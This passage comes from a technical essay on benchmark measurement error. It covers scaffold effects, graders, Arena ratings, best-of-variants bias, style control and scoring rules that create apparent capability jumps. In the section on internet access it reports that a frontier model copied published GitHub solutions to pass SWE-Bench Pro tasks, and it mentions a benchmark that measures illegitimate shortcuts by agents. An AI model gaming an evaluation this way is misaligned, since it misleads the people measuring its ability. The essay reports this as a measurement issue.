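For agents, the scaffold matters more than the wording of the question. It determines which tools the model has, how it receives their output, what stays in its context and when it must stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

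Public leaderboards show even larger differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For models submitted with more than one scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. These comparisons are observational, and a team that built a better scaffold may also have put more work into the rest of its entry.

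A controlled test found smaller differences in percentage points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The table shows these results and some earlier ones on the log-odds scale.

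| What changed | Model and test | Lowest and highest score | Difference in log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, law school test | 56.6%, 57.9% | 0.05 | Ku |
| Separator | GPT-4o, MMLU | 33.0%, 78.6% | 2.01 | Su and colleagues |
| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9%, 55.4% | 0.38 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
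| Scaffold | GLM-5.3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6%, 96.6% | 0.27 | Dan and colleagues |
| Scaffold | Kimi K3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0%, 97.7% | 0.57 | Dan and colleagues |
| Scaffold | Inkling, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1%, 91.6% | 0.72 | Dan and colleagues |

Kimi K3's gap of 1.7 points is larger in log-odds than Opus 4.5's gap of 9.5 points, because Kimi K3 scored so close to 100%. The GLM-5.3 gap could easily be due to chance.

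Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% of the variance in individual pass-or-fail results to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold, and 0.4% to scaffolds suiting some models better than others. These shares are small because most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and from chance. The two scaffold terms together equal about a quarter of the model's variance, so the typical scaffold effect was about half the size of the typical difference between these three models.

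The scaffold also matters more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, where 1 is full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide uncertainty intervals. In a small test, chance can look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and run-to-run noise alone was about two tasks.

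Internet access can change what a test measures. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 tasks equals nearly 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

Whether to correct for score gains from a better scaffold depends on the forecast. The gains are an artifact in a forecast about models, but part of the progress in a forecast about what complete AI systems can do. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the frontier. A history that switches from one method to the other measures models in one part and complete systems in the other.

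### Budgets, providers and graders

A time or token limit lowers a score only if the model would have used more. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them with the work it had done by then. Unlimited time could therefore have added at most 13 passes, or 2 points.

The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, but some providers did not allow that many. Other providers cut answers short or returned errors, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Epoch also found that providers served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. A score recorded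 in the first days after a release may therefore be too low, which can hide a jump in performance or make it appear only when someone repeats the test.

Different graders can give the same work different scores. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader could not apply its tests if the agent had edited certain files, which caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The repaired grader had no such failures.

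Language models used as graders agree well when they only have to compare a reply with a known answer. Hua and colleagues graded the ARC-Challenge results with two models, and the average scores differed by less than one point. Graders can agree much less when they must interpret behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take illegitimate shortcuts, and on one family of tasks the measured rate was 11.7% with one model grader and 21.0% with the other. The grader's prompt also affects the results. When Polo and colleagues gave a grader 100 versions of its instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

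### Differences between contributors

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came close to measuring the share of score variation that comes from test conditions. They divided the variance in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks, among several sources. Contributors, the people and organisations that submitted the models, accounted for 8.6%, or 7.8% after adjusting for model size. Architecture accounted for 4.2%.

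Differences in difficulty between the six benchmarks made up 43% of the total, but they don't affect the history of a single benchmark. Without them, the contributor share is about 15%. Hardy and colleagues warn that this share is not random noise. Contributors also differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods, which can produce real differences in capability. Subtracting the whole share as measurement error would make real gains look more uniform, and jumps rarer, than they were.

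### Random errors and lasting steps

The effect of a protocol on a noise distribution depends on how long the protocol stays in use. Let $u_{m,c}$ be the effect of protocol $c$ on the score of model $m$, in log-odds. We can write it as

$$u_{m,c}=a_c+b_{m,c}$$

where $a_c$ is the average effect on all models and $b_{m,c}$ is how far this model departs from that average. If two releases share a protocol, $a_c$ cancels in the gain, but the $b$ terms remain. This is why a fixed prompt still leaves some error.

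If testers choose a new format for every release, neither part cancels. The format then acts as random error and adds $2\tau^2$ to the variance of recorded gains, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $u$. Averaging each score over several formats reduces this added variance. A format that happens to raise one release's score also tends to make the next recorded gain smaller, because that gain is measured from the raised score.

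If the invented developer's scores are near 50% and vary across formats with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as in the early studies, the format noise is about 0.10 log-odds, the same as the run-to-run noise. This added noise raises the variance of recorded gains from 0.03 to 0.05. If gains are normally distributed, the chance of a recorded gain of at least 0.80 rises from 0.2% to 1.3%, while the chance of a true gain that large is below one in a million.

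A lasting protocol change produces one step in the series. If the developer adopts a new scaffold that adds 0.38 log-odds, as Claude Code did for Opus 4.5, the expected gain at that release becomes 0.68, and the chance that the recorded gain reaches 0.80 is about 25%. Later gains return to normal because both scores being compared include the new scaffold.

In a history of 20 gains, this step would raise the expected variance only from 0.030 to about 0.037. But it might create the only apparent jump, and a forecaster who counted jumps would then estimate that one occurs in every 20 gains. If the change instead lowers scores by 0.38, as blocking internet access might, a true gain of 0.80 would look like a gain of 0.42.

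### Correcting for a protocol change

The correction starts with a log of each score's test conditions:

- the template, worked examples and answer-extraction rule
- the scaffold and its version
- the tools and internet access
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts
- the reasoning setting and the company serving the model
- the grader and its instructions
- the date and the number of questions

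A scaffold's name does not fully describe the test conditions. Liu and colleagues found three submissions that combined the epam-ai-run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. It also helps to record who ran the test, since databases such as Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combine their own runs with results from outside leaderboards.

When the protocol changes, the best remedy is to rerun the most recent older model under the new conditions. The forecaster can then calculate the gain from two scores produced under the same protocol, as Anthropic did when it reran Claude Opus 4.6 after fixing its context bug. In the invented benchmark, the standard error of that gain is the usual 0.14, plus whatever remains from the $b$ terms.

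If that model is no longer available, other models can serve as anchors. The tester runs each anchor under both protocols, on the same questions, and subtracts the old log-odds from the new. The mean of these differences estimates the offset. Suppose five anchors give differences of 0.10, 0.28, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.62. The mean is 0.38 and the variance is 0.044. If run-to-run noise explains 0.02 of that variance, about 0.024 comes from the protocols affecting models differently.

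Now suppose that the last older model scored 50% with the old scaffold and the new model scores 66.8% with the new one. The recorded gain is 0.70 log-odds, and subtracting the offset leaves 0.32. The variance of the corrected gain has three parts:

$$0.020+0.024+\frac{0.044}{5}\approx0.053$$

Noise in the two scores, variation in the offset between models and error in the mean offset give a standard error of 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.77. The apparent near-jump is consistent with an average gain, no gain, or a gain almost large enough to count as a jump.

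A single offset fails if the scaffold helps some models and harms others. Liu and colleagues found that the order of two scaffolds reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The new protocol may also stretch the scale, so that stronger models gain more from it. Costa tests for stretching between benchmark versions with a regression that also suits protocol changes:

$$\text{logit}(\text{new score})=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(\text{old score})+\text{error}$$

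A slope $\beta$ of one means a constant offset. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from one would take roughly 23 to 31 models, far more than most testers can rerun. Testers with only a few anchors are safer choosing models that score close to the two releases in question.

If reruns are impossible, the forecaster has to widen the error on the gain measured across the change. How much to allow is a judgement, but 0.1 log-odds is probably enough for a change of prompt wording with a recent reasoning model. For a change of scaffold, the measured cases suggest about 0.4. In the invented example, that raises the standard error of the affected gain from 0.14 to about 0.42, so this gain provides little evidence about whether a jump occurred. The extra error belongs only to that gain, because spreading it over the whole history would make the other gains look noisier than they are and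 could hide real jumps among them.

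## Ratings built from human preferences

Some histories of AI progress record ratings instead of the share of questions a model gets right. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these votes agreed well with the judgments of expert raters. But Arena has no fixed questions or graders, so its ratings can move for reasons that don't arise on an ordinary benchmark.

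### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance that a voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent in place of a question, so the method is a close relative of item response theory. The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

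$$\sum_n \left[y_n\log P_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-P_n)\right]$$

where $P_n$ is the predicted chance that the first model wins vote $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the overall level is arbitrary. Arena has fixed it by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1114. It spaces the ratings as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

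$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

| Rating gap (points) | Log-odds | Expected share of votes for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% |

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) estimated that a typical Arena model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 rating points, or 15 a month.

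One unit of log-odds is about 174 rating points. If the invented developer's gains carried over unchanged to voters' preferences, the average gain of 0.30 would be 52 points and a gain of 0.80 would be 139 points. They might not, because a model's chance of answering correctly is different from its chance of pleasing a voter.

### Vote counts and single votes

If a model meets equally strong opponents whose ratings are known exactly, and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after $n$ votes is

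$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{400}{\ln 10}\times\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}\ \text{points}$$

Arena lists a model after it has received at least 1,000 votes. The standard error of its rating is about 11 points at 1,000 votes and about 3.5 at 10,000. Ties make the error somewhat smaller, while lopsided matches and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings make it larger.

*Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source rating code of the site then called LMArena, includes ratings fitted to 140,000 conversations from mid-2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1098 in its March preview, 1075 in its May preview and 1124 in its final version. The changes are −23 and +49 points, with standard errors of about 10 and 6 if the errors in the three scores are independent. Neighbouring changes share a score, so their errors are not independent. If chance had lowered the May score by 5 points, for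 example, the true changes would be −18 and +44.

Rankings are more sensitive than ratings to small changes in the votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, drops the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Dropping three votes changed the top five.

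Most other arenas were less sensitive. The top rank changed after dropping 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena and 18 of 10,501 on WebDev Arena. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top rank required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes. Basketball ratings were also fragile, since dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team.

These are worst cases, and random losses of data would rarely remove exactly the right votes. They also concern the order of models with nearly equal ratings. For a model with 5,000 votes, one loss to a much weaker opponent lowers the rating by only about 0.2 points. The result is a strong reason not to measure jumps in ranks, but it hardly affects a distribution fitted to rating gains. It matters more for series that keep only record scores, since a few votes can decide whether a model enters the series.

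Arena now reports a "rank spread" next to each rank, which is the range of positions that the models' confidence intervals allow.

### Changing opponents and prompts

The Bradley-Terry model can compare two AI models that were never matched directly, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them. This works only if each model's strength stays the same across prompts and over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when strength varies. It gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the mix from the first kind to the second halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the simulation removed D before the shift, the data included its early losses to B but not the wins it would have had later, so the final ranking put B too high and D too low.

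Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena's matches, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If two groups of models have no matches between them, the votes cannot determine the rating gap between the groups.

Unequal vote counts are a related problem. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems, which found that Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to battles that are rare in the data, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The weights correct for unequal numbers but widen the intervals, and they cannot make up for votes that a retired model never received on newer prompts.

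Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that prompts changed again in May 2025, when a new interface let users continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then received the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and including them lowered the ratings of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models.

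In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. It planned to add such votes from as far back as March, so some ratings could change after publication.

### Stricter voters

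Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters had higher standards than earlier ones.

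In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change, which is reassuring for ratings based on comparisons, but the extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes. If the fit counts "both are bad" votes as ties, rating gaps shrink. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of decisive votes and there are no other ties. As the "both are bad" share rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the fitted gap falls from 122 points to 110, although neither model has changed. Gains in later years would then look about a tenth smaller than equal gains in earlier years.

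### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can test several versions of a model on Arena under code names and release only the one with the highest rating. To look for such tests, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard and 10 from Google.

Suppose that $N$ variants are equally good and that each rating has an independent, normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest rating will on average be too high by

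$$\text{bias}=m_N\,\sigma,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ such variables. For ten variants it is about 1.54. Singh and colleagues prove that the bias is positive for any distribution of errors with some spread, as long as there are at least two variants.

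| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Bias with 1,000 votes each (points) | Bias with 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In its reply to the paper, Arena put the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14, but it doesn't account for ties. If 30% of votes are ties between evenly matched models, the bias falls to about 12, close to Arena's figure.

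Singh and colleagues give larger figures from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in the paper's summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text. Sampling error cannot produce effects that large with thousands of votes. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the variants must have differed in true strength. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes real differences with luck and that its outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of spread. Arena also argues that a benchmark should help developers pick a better model.

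If the variants' true strengths and rating errors are normally distributed with standard deviations $s$ and $\sigma$, the best recorded rating exceeds the variants' average true strength by an expected $m_N\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. A fraction $\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of this excess is error. With ten variants, a true spread of 25 points and 1,000 votes each, the excess is 42 points. Of these, 7 are error and 35 are a real advantage with Arena's voters, though not necessarily a gain in capability.

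Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere twice, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that chance could easily produce this 17-point difference, since each rating had a 95% interval of about ±21 points. Reporting only the higher rating would still have moved the developer up several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

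New votes reduce the bias. If each variant had $n_0$ votes before selection and the winner receives $n_1$ more, a rating based on all its votes keeps a fraction $n_0/(n_0+n_1)$ of the original bias. A 17-point bias from 1,000 votes falls to about 4 points after 3,000 more. Using only the votes cast after selection removes the bias.

### Llama 4 and Arena's current rules

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Arena had been testing an experimental version, different from the one Meta had released. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, it was "optimized for conversationality". Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000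 of the model's battles and added the released version to the site. In Arena's later sample, the experimental version was still ninth, at 1067 points, and the released version was outside the top ten.

More votes would have made the rating more precise without correcting this error, because the rated model was an experimental version that the public could not use. A forecaster who entered its rating under Llama 4's release date would have recorded a gain that the released model did not achieve.

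Training on Arena's own data may have a large effect as well. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The model's win rate against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain would be about 200 points on the rating scale. Its score on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and is not representative of its live votes. The experiment also began with no Arena data, so it probably overstates what a developer already training for chat could gain.

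Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time. Arena has not adopted either proposal. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains Arena's current rules, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Other rules have become stricter. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a model tested before release "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. A developer that wants a rating at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

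Arena also revises ratings after publication. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July. A history assembled from old screenshots or news reports will therefore mix ratings calculated by several methods.

### Style control

Voters may prefer long, neatly formatted answers even when the content is no better. Arena estimates this effect by adding style to the regression:

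$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{1-P(i\text{ beats }j)}=\theta_i-\theta_j+\sum_k\gamma_k(x_{ik}-x_{jk})$$

Here $x_{ik}$ measures feature $k$ of model $i$'s answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the first version, which used answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each scaled to make pairs of answers comparable. The fitted $\theta$ estimates how a model would do against an opponent with the same style.

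After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to share first place.

The regression adjusts only for the features it includes, so it may miss a style that voters like but nobody has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to emoji and emotional tone, and warned that such estimates are observational. A longer answer may win because it is more thorough, in which case the regression would wrongly subtract part of the model's quality.

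For a history of gains, style control matters most when a developer changes its models' style. A lasting change adds one step to the unadjusted series, as a new scaffold does. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, so it is reasonable to apply one set to the whole history. But the effects of style differ between kinds of use, and in August 2025 LMArena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that reason.

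### Fitting jumps to Arena ratings

Random error in the votes is manageable. If the invented developer's models have 1,000 votes each, the standard error of a gain is about 16 points, or 0.09 log-odds, compared with 0.14 on the 400-question benchmark. If true gains had a standard deviation of 17 points, this error would raise the standard deviation of recorded gains to 23. A gain of 139 points would then be 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a gain at least that large is about one in 10,000.

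Choosing the highest-rated of several equally good variants inflates a release's rating, but it distorts the gains between releases mainly when the number of variants changes. If every release is the best of ten, each rating is too high by about the same amount, so the bias cancels from the gains. The noise also shrinks, because the highest of ten errors has a standard deviation of only 0.59 standard errors. A developer that moves from one variant to ten adds 17 points to a single gain at 1,000 votes. This is a third of the average gain, far too little to turn an average gain into a jump of 139.

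Lasting effects on ratings are the main obstacle to measuring capability jumps. A model version tuned to please voters, a new response style or a different mix of prompts can move a rating as much as an ordinary release does. When such a change coincides with a release, a distribution fitted to the ratings will overstate the probability of a capability jump. Stricter voters and a growing share of ties shrink the gaps between models, which makes jumps look less likely than they are.

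A forecaster can use Arena ratings to estimate a distribution of changes in voter preference between model releases, if they recompute the ratings from individual votes. Arena periodically releases some of its voting data, and the Arena-Rank code is public. The best comparisons use two successive models that were on the site during the same weeks, count only votes cast after both became public, and apply the same style adjustment to both. The published ratings alone are not enough to estimate a distribution of capability jumps, because they don't show how much of each gain came from tuning the model to voters' preferences.

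Even a carefully rebuilt rating series may miss a jump on difficult work. Arena's Expert category contains only 5.5% of the platform's prompts, but it separates models more sharply than the general mix. A large gain confined to those prompts would barely change the overall rating. A separate rating fitted to the expert votes would reveal the gain, but a model with 10,000 votes in total would have only about 550 expert votes, and the standard error of its rating would rise from 3.5 points to about 15.

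## Scoring rules that turn smooth gains into jumps

Many benchmarks give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer takes many steps, a small improvement at each step can produce a large rise in the score. Suppose that a question has $L$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of a correct answer is then

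$$a=\underbrace{p\times p\times\cdots\times p}_{L\text{ times}}=p^L$$

| Chance of getting one step right | Log-odds of one step | Accuracy on 30-step questions | Log-odds of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 4% | −3.12 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 21% | −1.30 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 55% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74% | 1.04 |

Converting accuracy to log-odds does not remove the distortion. For small improvements,

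$$\frac{\text{gain in log-odds of the whole answer}}{\text{gain in log-odds of one step}}=\frac{L(1-p)}{1-p^L}$$

With 30 steps, this ratio is 3.1 when $p$ is 90% and 1.2 when $p$ is 99%. Gains by weak models therefore look much larger than equal gains by strong ones.

Suppose the invented developer's models take a new test of 400 questions with 30 steps each. The first model gets 90% of steps right, and every later release adds exactly 0.30 to the log-odds of getting a step right. The expected accuracy of the first eight models is 4%, 9%, 17%, 27%, 37%, 48%, 58% and 67%. The seven gains in the log-odds of accuracy are 0.84, 0.69, 0.57, 0.50, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.37. The first is above the 0.80 threshold for a jump, although nothing unusual happened at that release. The gains have a standard deviation of 0.17, although the true gains are identical and the calculation includes no run-to-run noise.

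A different transformation removes most of the effect, even if the forecaster doesn't know $L$. Taking logarithms of $a=p^L$ twice gives

$$-\ln(-\ln a)=-\ln L-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The $\ln L$ term cancels when we subtract one release's value from the next. When $p$ is close to 1, the remaining term changes by almost the same amount as the log-odds of a step. On this scale, the first gain is 0.29 instead of 0.84.

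The formula $p^L$ assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, which they rarely are. If a model gets every step right on half of the questions and 80% of steps right on the other half, it averages 90% per step. The formula then gives an accuracy of 4%, but the model's actual accuracy is about 50%. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will also score higher than the formula predicts. The formula can therefore help check how much the scoring rule could matter, but it is a poor substitute for scoring the steps directly.

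### Pass marks and multiple choice

A pass mark can have the same effect on an answer that has no separate steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form

$$A=P(Z>\tau)$$

where $Z$ is the quality of an answer on a continuous scale and $\tau$ is the pass mark. Suppose that quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 and that the pass mark is 70. As average quality rises from 60 to 65, 70 and 75, the pass rate rises from 2% to 16%, 50% and 84%. With a standard deviation of 15, the same improvement takes the pass rate from 25% to only 63%. The rise is steepest when the answers are all of similar quality, because they then cross the pass mark together.

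Multiple-choice grading often treats the option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. With more options, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 40% to the correct option out of four. The model scores 1 if the other 60% is split evenly among the wrong options, and 0 if one of them gets all of it.

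### Scores of zero

A short test can make a weak model appear to have no ability. A model with accuracy $a$ has a $(1-a)^n$ chance of getting none of $n$ questions right. If the invented developer had an earlier model that got 80% of steps right, its accuracy on 30-step questions would be 0.12%, and it would score zero on a 400-question test about 61% of the time. A model that got 85% of steps right would still score zero about 5% of the time.

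A series of scores that starts with zeros looks like a flat line followed by a sudden rise. The zeros also break the log-odds calculation, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. The forecaster should treat a zero on $n$ questions as an upper limit on the true score of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 0.75% for 400 questions. Adding a small constant to every zero, a common way to avoid infinite values, lets the choice of constant determine the size of the first gain.

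### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would fail to predict it. If many abilities appear this way, past gains are a poor guide to the chance of a jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules had probably produced the reported cases of emergent abilities. They gave arithmetic problems to four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and performance improved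 smoothly. For an answer of $L$ tokens, each correct with probability $p$, this distance is roughly $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises.

The number of questions also affected the apparent jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with $p^L$. The gaps between model sizes would also have made the jump look sharper, since the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

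Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on it. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each rule, since a rule used on most tasks would account for most of the claims anyway. Their rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is better evidence, since the jumps disappeared when the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, replaced multiple-choice grade.

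Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained image models of different sizes to compress and rebuild pictures. The average error fell smoothly as the models grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

They warned that searching many results will turn up some jumps by chance. By their counts, BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations. They also said their results do not rule out emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics.

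### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. It usually falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so it is a natural scale for checking whether an ability appears suddenly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

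Du and colleagues still found a threshold on the exam questions when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or with the Brier score. They also objected to how earlier work had used continuous metrics. On a four-option test, a model that always gives 100% to option A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives 25% to each option has 0.75, which is much better even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 could therefore hide the point at which a model begins to learn the subject. The probability of the correct answer can mislead in the same way if the wrong answers also become more probable.

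However, Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps. In a benchmark history, this would appear as a run of near-zero gains followed by a run of ordinary ones. A single distribution fitted to both would be too wide, but the bend alone would not produce one extreme gain.

Pretraining loss is also an unreliable guide to performance on many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose suddenly, or fell as the loss improved. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, switching from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

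### Differences between training runs

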